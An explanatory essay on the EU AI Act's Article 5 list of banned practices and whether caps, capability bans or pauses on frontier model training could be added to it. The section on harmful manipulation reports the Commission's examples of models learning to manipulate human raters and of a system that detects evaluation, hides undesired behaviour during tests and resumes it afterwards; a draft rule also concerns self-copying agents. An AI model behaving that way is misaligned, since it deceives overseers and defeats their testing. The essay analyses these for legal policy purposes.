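# Banned AI practices in risk-based law, and whether they could include limits on frontier development

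## What the list of banned AI practices is, and what it is being asked to hold

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages, the last in August 2028. The law is risk-based, meaning it sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, puts stricter rules on the more dangerous ones, and bans a handful outright. The bans are in Article 5, the EU's prohibited list, which mostly forbids particular uses of AI and the supply of systems for those uses.

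Frontier development, the training and improvement of the most capable general-purpose models, is a different activity from the AI practices the EU already bans. Some people want the law to limit it too, with a cap, a ban or a pause. The question is whether such a limit could go on the EU's list of banned practices.

### Sorting by risk

Risk-based regulation is older than AI law. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers thought over-regulation was burdening industry and wanted regulators to spend their limited time where it was most needed. Fry takes the basic procedure from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. A regulator decides who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assesses the cases, sorts them into categories, and ties each category to institutions and resources.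 European meat inspection works roughly this way. If an examination of an animal or carcass points to a danger such as salmonella, inspectors examine it further, while the rest get less scrutiny. Industry likes this approach because it leaves low-risk businesses alone. A risk-based law therefore leaves most activity free by design and rarely bans anything outright.

The AI Act's legal definition of risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels:

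- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the practice. Social scoring, where an AI system rates people on their behaviour, is one example.
- High risk: the law allows the system if it meets strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Software that sorts CVs for employers is in this group. The requirements start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses like this one, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
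- Transparency risk: the law asks for disclosure. A company that runs a chatbot has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no rules. Spam filters are here, along with the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* both call the third level "limited" risk, one of the two names in use.

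The law assigns risk levels to uses of AI. The same language model can run inside a spam filter, a customer-service chatbot and a CV sorter, and these three products fall on three different levels. The model itself has no level, since the four levels "only apply to AI systems", as the Bundesnetzagentur states.

Legislators dealt with general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build many different systems from them. All providers of such models have duties on matters like transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is separate from the Act's risk levels for AI systems. A model with systemic risk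 is legal, and the chapter contains no list of forbidden models.

Drawing on Black, Fry objects to the whole scheme, arguing that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk because nobody can calculate how likely the bad outcomes are or how bad they would be. The objection matters more for frontier models than for CV sorters, and it has some force there because the worst outcomes people fear from frontier models have no past cases to count. It is weaker against the top level of the scheme, where practices are banned. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) explains the bans by the fact that nobody can use these practices without risking the Union's fundamental rights and values. Legislators can judge a practice unacceptable on that ground without estimating a probability.

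### The words that decide what the law reaches

Most of the difficulty with adding a limit on frontier development to the list of banned practices comes from a few definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. They are easiest to follow through an invented case.

When a company finishes training a language model, it has a component with no interface and no users. Adding a chat window can be enough to make the model part of an AI system, which is a working product that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission explains that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems, because they usually have some form of interface.

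The company then offers its chatbot to customers in Germany. Lawyers call this placing on the market, which means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The company is now a provider, meaning someone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. A hospital that uses the chatbot for its letters is a deployer, meaning someone who uses a system professionally. A patient who chats with it at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

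The Act also covers systems that are "put into service", meaning that the provider supplies the system directly to a deployer for its first use, or uses it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. A firm that builds a system for its own staff and never sells it can therefore still fall under the Act. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act applies the term "putting into service" only to systems, not to models on their own.

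None of these events had happened during the six months of training. The company had not placed anything on the market or put anything into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The plain wording of this exception covers a model that has never left the laboratory. It is harder to say whether the duties in the chapter on general-purpose models still apply during training, because that depends on the chapter's details. For Article 5, the starting point is that the EU's terms for AI products begin to apply when a product leaves the laboratory, and frontier development happens before then.

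The last term is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A machine that did a billion billion operations every second would need almost 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### A list that has started to grow

Article 5 began to apply on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before the Act's general start date. It then banned eight practices by the Commission's count, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and live facial recognition by police in public places.

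The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first addition to the list this summer. The new entry bans AI systems that generate sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the new ban does not apply until 2 December 2026. The Commission counts it as a ninth practice, though some people will count ten because the legal text splits it into two points, (ba) and (bb).

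The EU can extend the list and has done so once, less than two years after the original bans took effect. That precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to add another practice.

### Why people who want a frontier limit look here

Of the four risk levels, only the top one is a ban. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet certain conditions, chatbots are lawful if they come with a notice, and spam filters are lawful without either. If someone thinks no conditions could make a certain kind of AI acceptable, the top level is the only one where it would fit.

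The wider campaign for "red lines" has similar aims. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers now count more than 300 prominent signatories, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a co-rapporteur. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and say they want prohibitions on development as well as deployment and use. They endorse no particular red line, so signing the call does not imply support for a cap on training.

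Writers routinely cite Article 5 as an existing red line. The Future of Privacy Forum uses the term in the title of *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* frames the task as deciding which AI systems "should not be developed or deployed", and then turns to the Act's prohibitions. That phrase groups development with deployment as if one kind of rule covered both. People call both a ban on a use and a ban on building something red lines, which makes the step from the existing list to a frontier limit look shorter than it is.

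A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, more carefully separates red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A red line on a use prohibits people from directing a system to do something, even if the system is able to do it. A red line on a behaviour requires developers to design the system so that it never does the thing, even when instructed to, and to show this before release. The post fairly describes the EU's "unacceptable risk tier" as an example of red lines on uses. A behavioural red line comes closer to regulating development, but it still lets a company train as large and capable a model as it likes, provided the company can prove that the model stays within bounds.

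### Three draft rules

A limit on frontier development can take several forms, and the law would treat them differently. Three short drafts make the differences visible:

- Draft rule A, the compute cap: "no one may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP".
- Draft rule B, the capability ban: "no one may develop an AI system able to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help".
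- Draft rule C, the conditional pause: "no model above a set size may be trained further until an authority finds it safe".

These are illustrations, and a legislator would have to choose the number, the capability and the authority. They are deliberately blunt because Article 5 is a list of things people may not do.

The compute cap limits the size of a training run. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the total compute before the run starts, so it knows in advance whether the run would break the rule. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A smaller model with better training methods may be able to do more than a larger one, and the cap would still allow it.

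The capability ban targets the danger directly. A capability is what a system is able to do, whatever anyone uses it for. Self-copying suits such a rule fairly well. The post on the OECD site argues that self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", which is very hard to pin down, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But the post is about systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, while draft B covers any system *able* to copy itself, including one that never would. Developers also usually find out what a system can do by testing it after it is built, so they could break draft B without knowing it until the test results came in.

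Draft C, the conditional pause, is a limit that can be lifted. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation unrelated to Article 19 of the Act, distinguishes a red line from a moratorium. The clearest way for a legislature to draw a red line is to pass a ban. A moratorium is a temporary stop that gives people time to study a technology's effects on society and see whether safeguards work. Draft C resembles a moratorium, but it stops a technology's training, while ARTICLE 19 has deployment in mind. It also has no end date and lasts until the authority makes its finding. If the authority never makes one, the pause is a ban in practice. If it makes one quickly, the pause is closer to a licence. Either way, the rule means "not yet", so it fits oddly on a list of practices that are never allowed.

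All three drafts are also broader than the law they would join. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) reports the Commission's view that military applications, national security and scientific research fall outside the Act, and so outside Article 5, although the Commission wants authorities to read these exclusions narrowly. A compute cap inside Article 5 would therefore not bind a defence ministry, even if it began with "no one", as Draft A does.

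Whether any of the drafts could go on the list comes down to six tests:

1. Does the wording fit? Article 5 deals with placing on the market, putting into service and using AI systems. Drafts A and C are about training models, and draft B is about developing a system.
2. Does it qualify? The existing items are there because legislators judged them incompatible with the Union's values and rights. A training run of a certain size has no obvious victim.
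3. Can anyone draft it precisely enough? "Able", "safe" and "a set size" each need a definition that a company can apply before it acts.
4. Does the EU have the power to adopt it? The first purpose in Article 1 of the Act, as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, is "to improve the functioning of the internal market", and draft rules A and B would stop some products from ever reaching that market.
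5. Can an authority enforce it? Banned products turn up in shops, offices and police stations, where inspectors can find them. A training run takes place in a data centre, possibly on another continent.
6. Is there a better place for it? The AI Office, the Commission's office for supervising general-purpose models, already has powers over the companies that all three drafts are aimed at, and those powers come from a different chapter.

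## How to read an item on the list: what Article 5 forbids and what it leaves alone

Whether a frontier limit would fit the wording of Article 5 depends on how the existing items are structured. Each item names an act, such as selling or using an AI system, and describes the kind of system the act must involve. Most items add a purpose, setting, effect or harm, and some end with exceptions.

Lawyers call these parts the elements of a prohibition, and usually all of them must be present for the ban to apply. García Majado shows how this works for the item on predicting crime. The ban covers only systems that assess individual people, so it leaves out software that predicts which streets will see burglaries. It covers only predictions, so it also leaves out tools for investigating a crime that has already happened. Finally, the predictions must rest solely on profiling or personality traits.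 The law firm Squire Patton Boggs adds on its blog, Privacy World, that other facts take a prediction outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token detail.

The table breaks down the eight original items in the 2024 text, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It leaves out the 2026 ban on AI-made sexual imagery. "All three" means placing on the market, putting into service and use. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face.

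| Item | Acts it bans | AI system it covers | What else must be true | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | All three | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | None |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | All three | Exploits weaknesses that come from age, disability, or a social or economic situation | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | None |
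| (c) Social scoring | All three | Rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion | None |
| (d) Predicting crime | All three | Assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime | The assessment rests solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
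| (e) Face scraping | All three | Creates or expands facial recognition databases | It does so by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| (f) Emotion recognition | All three | Infers people's emotions | The setting is a workplace or a place of education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | All three | Sorts individuals by their biometric data | The aim is to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or belief, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data sets; categorising data for law enforcement |
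| (h) Live biometric identification | Use only | Identifies people remotely in real time | The place is open to the public and the purpose is law enforcement | Looking for certain victims and missing people; serious threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects of listed serious crimes |

Fewer of the prohibitions depend on harm than the label "unacceptable risk" might suggest. Only (a) and (b) require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and the ban on social scoring requires unfair treatment. García Majado calls these prohibitions relative, because the same system can be legal or illegal depending on the effects of its use. She calls (d) to (g) absolute, because a company can violate them without anyone showing a bad result. "Absolute" is a strong word for the ban on emotion recognition, which is limited to settings such as the workplace. Still, these four items show that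 a prohibition need not require harm, which helps the case for the three draft rules, none of which mentions harm.

### The Commission's guidelines

The most detailed reading of Article 5 is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines run to well over 100 pages and contain dozens of examples. The Commission says they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The law firm WSGR noted in February that the Commission had approved the draft but not yet formally adopted it. The Italian legal site BioDiritto, in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dates the adoption to July 2025.

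Companies and national authorities will rely on the guidelines anyway, because they have little other guidance. In them, the Commission says authorities should interpret the scope of the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. If added to the list, a limit on frontier development would probably be read narrowly too. If it were unclear whether some activity counted as "training", or whether a system was "able" to do something, the doubt would tend to favour the company.

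### Harmful manipulation

Item (a) has the longest chain of conditions. By the Commission's count there are four:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The person's ability to make an informed decision drops appreciably, and they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
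4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. One example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise hard without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and a heart attack is a likely result. Bruises would not normally count as significant harm. Authorities judge significance by factors such as severity, the number of people affected, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible.

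The Commission's guidelines say that nobody has to intend the harm, and that a distorting effect is enough even if nobody aimed at it. Privacy World reports nearly the opposite, that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's own benefit may be allowed. The Commission's version better fits Article 5's words "objective, or the effect".

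The ban can apply even when a system learned to manipulate on its own. A model may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from reinforcement learning that rewards outputs people rate highly, if manipulating the raters leads to higher ratings. The Commission also gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour during the test, and resumes afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight, and says the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

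That example is the closest the original list comes to what people fear from frontier models, but it still has to meet all four conditions to be banned. A system that cheats on its safety tests inside a laboratory has not distorted anyone's behaviour in the marketplace, and nobody has supplied it to anyone. The Commission says explicitly that developers are free to experiment with techniques that item (a) could cover in a consumer product.

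Much persuasion is also lawful after a system is released. A chatbot that makes things up by accident does not normally count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and built in suitable safeguards. Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", according to the guidelines, as quoted by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Item (a) does not ban subliminal techniques as such. WSGR gives the example of a language-learning system that uses them, which is allowed provided it works transparently and respects the user's autonomy.

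### Emotion recognition

Item (f) is shorter and applies even if no one is harmed. A call centre breaks it by using webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. WSGR lists other examples from the guidelines, including a college that uses AI to infer whether students are paying attention and a company that reads candidates' emotions during recruitment.

The same call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, according to a Commission paragraph cited by Inside Privacy. A shop's chatbot may infer a customer's mood from the way they type, and an advertising billboard may change its display to suit a passer-by's emotions. The software could be identical in every case, with only the person it is used on changing. García Majado finds this boundary hard to explain, since the legislators worried that emotion recognition is unreliable, and it is no more reliable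 on customers.

Practices that Article 5 does not ban can still be regulated. Emotion recognition systems outside the ban are high-risk under the Act, and Privacy World notes that deployers must tell people when they are exposed to one. Neither the ban nor these rules cover software that detects, for example, a pilot's fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions.

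Item (f) bars employers from using an emotion detector on staff and providers from marketing one for that purpose, but it does not stop a company from making a much better one. Draft B, the capability ban, would apply in every setting.

### Live identification by police

Item (h) concerns systems that identify people at a distance as they walk past, usually by comparing camera images with a database of faces. It bans only using them for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. A company may develop and sell one, and a police force may buy it. García Majado sees no clear reason why legislators were more lenient here than in the other seven items.

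The police may also use it, in three situations. They may search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or against a real threat of a terrorist attack. And they may look for suspects of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The procedure for doing this takes up most of the rest of Article 5:

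- The country must first have a national law that permits some or all of these uses.
- The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, registration can follow later.
- For each use, they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, with limits on time, place and the person they are looking for.
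- In urgent cases they can start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data.

García Majado comments that this looks more like a detailed set of rules for using the technology than a prohibition. She has a point, and it supports draft C, the conditional pause, because the first section of Article 5's list already contains one thing that nobody may do unless an authority agrees.

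Under item (h), however, a court decides on one search at a time and checks it against purposes that legislators wrote into the law. Under draft C, an authority would decide whether a whole model was "safe", with no standard for this in the text. Even item (h) leaves a lot to judgement. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) translated Article 5 into formal logic so that proof software could reason about its bans. The software handled the prohibitions correctly, but she singles out the phrase "strictly necessary" as fuzzy, meaning it can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

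Item (h) does not cover private companies acting on their own behalf, but other laws may. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona used facial recognition to keep out people with restraining orders for offences against its staff or property. García Majado reports that Spain's data protection agency penalised the company under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 expressly leaves bans in other EU laws intact, so a practice missing from the list can still be illegal.

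### The hardest case: tools that build face databases

Item (e) is hard to square with the claim that Article 5 bans only uses. It covers AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which means collecting faces in bulk from websites or camera footage without looking for anyone in particular. That sounds like a ban on making something, because a company that runs such a tool may be gathering material for a product that does not exist yet. Item (e) requires no harm and has no exceptions. Someone could argue that if the EU can ban a company from building a face database, it can ban a company from building a model in the same way.

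The elements of item (e) weaken this argument. A company breaks the item when it supplies or uses a scraping system, so the banned act is still one of the usual three. An engineer who writes the scraper in a laboratory and never runs it for its purpose has done none of them. The database must also be for recognising people. Inside Privacy cites the Commission's view that databases of faces for training or testing AI models are out of scope if they do not identify anyone. Privacy World gives the example of a developer who scrapes faces to generate pictures of fictitious people. Item (e) also does not cover scraping voices or searching for one particular person's photos. Article 5 does not restrict any of these activities, though privacy law may.

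The claim therefore needs a small correction. Article 5 bans the supply and use of systems, and the use banned in item (e) is itself a step in building something else. Item (e) is the best precedent on the original list for restricting development, but it is awkward for draft A because the Commission interprets it as not covering the collection of training data.

A company could also argue that it scraped the faces while developing a recognition system, and that the Act exempts development before release. This defence would probably fail because the scraper is already in use for its intended purpose, even if the recognition system is unfinished.

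### Systems that can do almost anything

Most of these items describe a system with one purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can flatter, deceive, guess at emotions and write software, and its provider may not know how a given customer uses it. The Commission says the prohibitions apply to such systems too, and splits responsibility between the provider and the deployer.

A provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or be directly used for a banned practice. The Commission expects the provider to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. For a chatbot that could manipulate people, these might include safer design, technical barriers, restrictions on use and user controls. The provider's contract terms should rule out banned practices, and its instructions should explain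 what human oversight the system needs. After release, the provider has to keep monitoring and updating the system, although WSGR notes that this should not become general surveillance of customers. If the provider learns that a customer is breaking the ban, it has to act.

Safeguards help less when the ban depends on the setting. A provider whose system can infer emotions may not know whether the person on camera is an employee or a shopper. The Commission accepts that such a provider will rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions.

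The deployer's responsibility is wider than the provider's. Under Article 5, "use" includes any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, even if no one could have foreseen it. An employer who uses AI to infer staff emotions breaks the ban whether the provider's contract forbade this or didn't mention it. Deployers also must not bypass the provider's safety guardrails.

These expectations influence development, because a company cannot add every safeguard on the day of release and has to think about manipulation during training and testing. But the legal duty applies to the release. A company that trained a dangerously manipulative chatbot and kept it in the laboratory would not have violated Article 5.

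### What Article 2 takes out

Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, so its exclusions apply to Article 5 too. Three of them matter for a rule on training.

The most important exclusion is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The Commission explains this as part of the Act's "market-based logic". Privacy World equates the excluded period with the training stage. If legislators added a ban on training to Article 5 without changing Article 2(8), the Act would both forbid training and exempt it. A court might give priority to the newer and more specific rule, but drafters would be unwise to rely on that.

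The exclusion ends once a company releases the product, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A town that wants to test live facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to follow the Act, unless it uses one of the special testing schemes the Act provides.

It may also end before a frontier company releases a system, because a provider's own use of a system counts as putting it into service. The Commission says this covers "in-house development and deployment", but its example is a public authority that develops a tool for predicting benefit fraud and then deploys it, which suggests that development alone is not enough. So a company that gives its staff in Paris an unreleased coding agent for their daily work has arguably put a system into service. If it does this only in California, it generally has not, because the definition is limited to use in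 the Union.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that plans to sell its model could not use this exclusion, but a public research consortium that trained a very large model only for science perhaps could, even if the model exceeded the compute cap in draft A.

The exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes, in Article 2(3), covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for those purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from it. If a company also sells the same system to the police, the Act applies. García Majado calls this a very large exception and fears that governments will use national security as a pretext, because the term is broad and states may interpret it differently.

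This exclusion would be awkward to apply to training. It covers systems according to what they are exclusively for, but a general-purpose model halfway through training has no exclusive purpose. A training cap might therefore apply to a company training a model for both businesses and a defence ministry, but not to one training an equally large model for the ministry alone. Developers would then have a reason to do their largest runs under defence contracts.

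The Act also has a geographical limit. A European company may sell a banned system abroad, as long as nobody uses its output in the EU. García Majado mentions earlier sales by a French firm, which supplied facial recognition to police in Shanghai, and a Dutch firm, which supplied software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The European Parliament tried to ban such exports but failed in the negotiations. A training cap with the same scope could allow a laboratory in Europe to exceed the cap if it built models only for customers elsewhere.

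### The three drafts against the elements

None of the three drafts targets an act that Article 5 covers. Training or developing AI is neither placing it on the market nor putting it into service. It is also not "use" under Article 5, because the Commission applies that word only to systems already released or put into service.

Drafts A and C fail again because they are about models, while every item on the list is about AI systems. Draft B meets this requirement because it names an AI system.

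Next, the exclusion for development before release blocks drafts A and B completely. Draft C does slightly better, because under it a large model may not be "trained further", and some large models will already be on the market. Article 2(8) exempts development only before release, so an authority could argue that retraining a released model is no longer exempt. The company would reply that the retrained version is a new model, still in development. The answer might depend on how much the company had changed the model.

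Draft A's lack of a harm condition is not a problem in itself, since items (d) to (g) also lack one. But each of those items is defined by what the system does with people or their data. Draft A refers only to the amount of computation, and nothing on the original list is defined by size.

The words "no one" in drafts A and B also overstate the ban's reach, because someone who runs a self-copying program at home for fun would not have a deployer's duties, although the Commission says that criminal activity never counts as purely personal.

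Draft B comes closest to working. If legislators replaced "develop" with the three usual acts, it would match the form of items (a) to (g), and the exclusion for development would no longer defeat it. It could then stop a company from selling a self-copying agent in the EU or running one there for its own business, but the company could still build the agent, test it in the laboratory and keep it.

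## What qualifies a practice for the list, and who can add one

Even if legislators rewrote Article 5 so that it could cover model training, they would still need a reason to add training to the list. The Act calls its top level "unacceptable risk", which can mean two things, and the case for a frontier limit is much stronger under one of them.

On the scale reading, the list covers the practices with the highest risk. Risk combines probability with severity, the rules get stricter as risk rises, and past some point the law bans the practice. A practice that could kill millions of people would belong near the top of the scale even if that outcome were fairly unlikely. On the values reading, the list names practices that violate the EU's values, regardless of how probable a bad outcome is. Social scoring is on the list because of what it does to the people it rates, and a training run does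 nothing comparable to anyone.

### From a German pyramid to Recital 28

The scale came first. In 2018 the German government set up an expert body on algorithms and data, and the Data Ethics Commission (2019) went on to propose a "criticality pyramid" with five levels. A system's level depends on its potential for harm, which assessors judge by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be:

1. Zero or negligible potential for harm: no special measures.
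2. Some potential: measures such as transparency duties or a published risk assessment.
3. Regular or significant potential: the measures for level 2, plus others such as approval before use.
4. Serious potential: further oversight, such as a live interface through which the authority can watch the system at all times.
5. Untenable potential: a complete or partial ban.

Fortune (2019) gave killer robots as an example of level 5. The BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, used the English phrase "unacceptable potential for damages", which is closer to the label the EU later chose.

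This pyramid separates banned systems from regulated ones only by the amount of potential harm, so it is a pure case of the scale reading. Two of its features would appeal to supporters of a frontier limit. The German experts counted harm to society as a whole, which they thought could far exceed the sum of the harm to individuals. They also wanted assessors to look at a system from its development phase onwards, including its training data. Draft C, the conditional pause, would be a weaker candidate for a ban, because the pyramid puts prior approval at level 3.

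AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* predicted that the commission's ideas would soon reach Brussels, since Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had been a German minister and had promised EU-wide rules. It also warned that legislators could let a harmful system through by banning it only in part and adding a human to rubber-stamp its decisions. Article 5 now has a roughly similar exception for crime prediction that supports a human assessment, although that assessment must already be based on verifiable facts.

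The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI proposed a simpler scheme. The Commission thought a risk-based approach would make the rules effective without placing a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones. The scheme mainly divided applications into high-risk ones and the rest, and proposed no ban on either group. The German think tank cep summarised it as mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary ones for the rest.

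The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act again used the pyramid, with a list of bans at the top, and people explained the bans in different ways. The European Parliament, in a summary, called the banned systems a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The Martens Centre (2021), a think tank in Brussels, wrote that the practices violate fundamental rights or go against EU values. *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, in the legal journal eucrim, gives both explanations, describing unacceptable risk as a clear safety threat to people and as "contravening Union values".

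Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the German body, compared the two pyramids in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and warned that similar colours should not distract from "very important differences". Most of the differences she listed concern enforcement and individual rights, but she also saw little focus on the social implications of AI and asked whether the draft took enough account of risks to society at large. She thought the rules on live identification by police were not a real prohibition, a view García Majado also took four years later, and called them "somewhat an alien element in Article 5".

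The final Act justifies its bans mainly by reference to values. Recital 28, one of the introductory paragraphs giving the legislators' reasons, describes the banned practices as particularly harmful and abusive because they contradict human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy, the rule of law and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The word "safety" does not appear in those reasons. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first official review of the list, goes further and describes the practices as violating rights and values "by their inherent nature".

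### Can anyone calculate a risk to dignity?

The values reading fits poorly with the Act's definition of risk, which includes probability as well as severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, try to reconcile the two. Following a 2021 article by Mahler, they trace the definition to a technical approach that assumes risk can be calculated. They also cite Mahler, among other scholars, for the view that the banned systems pose excessive risks, which is a brief version of the scale reading.

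On the other side they cite Yeung and Bygrave, who understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do, and a boundary is either crossed or not. They also cite Gellert, and Malgieri and Santos, among others, who doubt that anyone can sensibly measure the value of a right. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in any of the official documents up to the 2025 guidelines.

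Their own answer starts from a flaw in multiplying probability by severity, the most obvious way to combine them. In an invented example, a CV sorter has a 40% chance each year of causing a harm that a regulator scores at 100, so its expected risk is 40. A frontier model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm scored at 10 million, so its expected risk is 10. By this measure the frontier model is safer, even though the harm it could cause is 100,000 times as severe.

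Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead takes a "severity-first" approach, in which legislators first ask how badly a practice interferes with people's rights and consider probability afterwards, if at all. Their main evidence is the ban on live identification by police, which applies regardless of how likely a particular search is to hurt someone. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability do mention likelihood, but Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a secondary check.

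They combine this with a balancing test, in which legislators weigh the harm against the purpose of the system, and then weigh the remaining risk against the cost of regulating it. This accounts for the exceptions, which are hard to explain on a strict values reading. For example, Article 5 allows systems that infer employees' emotions for medical and safety reasons, but a medical purpose shouldn't make the practice acceptable if it were wrong by its nature. When a practice damages the core of a fundamental right, though, they say the harm always outweighs the purpose.

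This account fits the list better than either pure reading does. It also helps supporters of a frontier limit. The harms they worry about are as severe as any, and the Charter includes a right to life, so they could argue that no purpose justifies risking that right on such a scale.

One problem with the argument for adding frontier development to the list is that most of the listed practices are themselves the violation, or come very close to it. An employer who monitors staff emotions has already intruded on them, whereas a company that trains a large model has not yet done anything to anyone's life. People object to the training because of what might happen next. A supporter could reply that face scraping is also on the list partly because of what comes after it, but the scraper has already collected images of real people's faces.

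The other problem is that somebody still has to estimate probability, because Gasiola and colleagues accept that a very low probability can move a practice down from banned to high-risk. They give the use of AI to create a bioweapon as an example of an event so rare, or so far ahead, that nobody can measure its probability. One statistician may assign zero probability to an event with no recorded cases, another may start from a prior estimate above zero, and a cautious regulator may use the top of the plausible range. The estimate also depends on what counts as the event, since the chance that one chatbot conversation ends in disaster is much smaller than the chance that at least one does within a year.

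The Act has no rule for choosing between these methods. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", where companies that classify their own systems pick the method that suits them. Both sides in a dispute over a frontier limit would also be tempted to do this.

### Why a risk-based law keeps its bans few

Neither reading explains why the list is so short. Securitisation, a theory from the Copenhagen School of international security studies, may explain it. The theory holds that politicians can turn an issue into a security matter by presenting it as a threat. If their audience accepts this, they have more freedom to take exceptional measures that would be hard to justify in normal politics.

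Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that treating something as a risk is a different kind of politics from treating it as a threat. In his terms, a threat directly causes harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible. The usual response to a risk is long-term, precautionary governance. His case was climate change, and he thought that scholars who said it had become a security issue were often looking at risk politics.

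The distinction between threats and risks suggests why the Act has thousands of words on managing high-risk systems and so few on banning anything. A CV sorter might discriminate, so the law regulates conditions that could lead to discrimination, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. A ban is closer to an exceptional measure, because it assumes that no amount of management would be enough. A law with many bans would no longer be about managing risk. On this view, a limit on frontier development doesn't fit easily among the Act's rules, because its supporters tend to talk about a threat, while the Act is built for risks.

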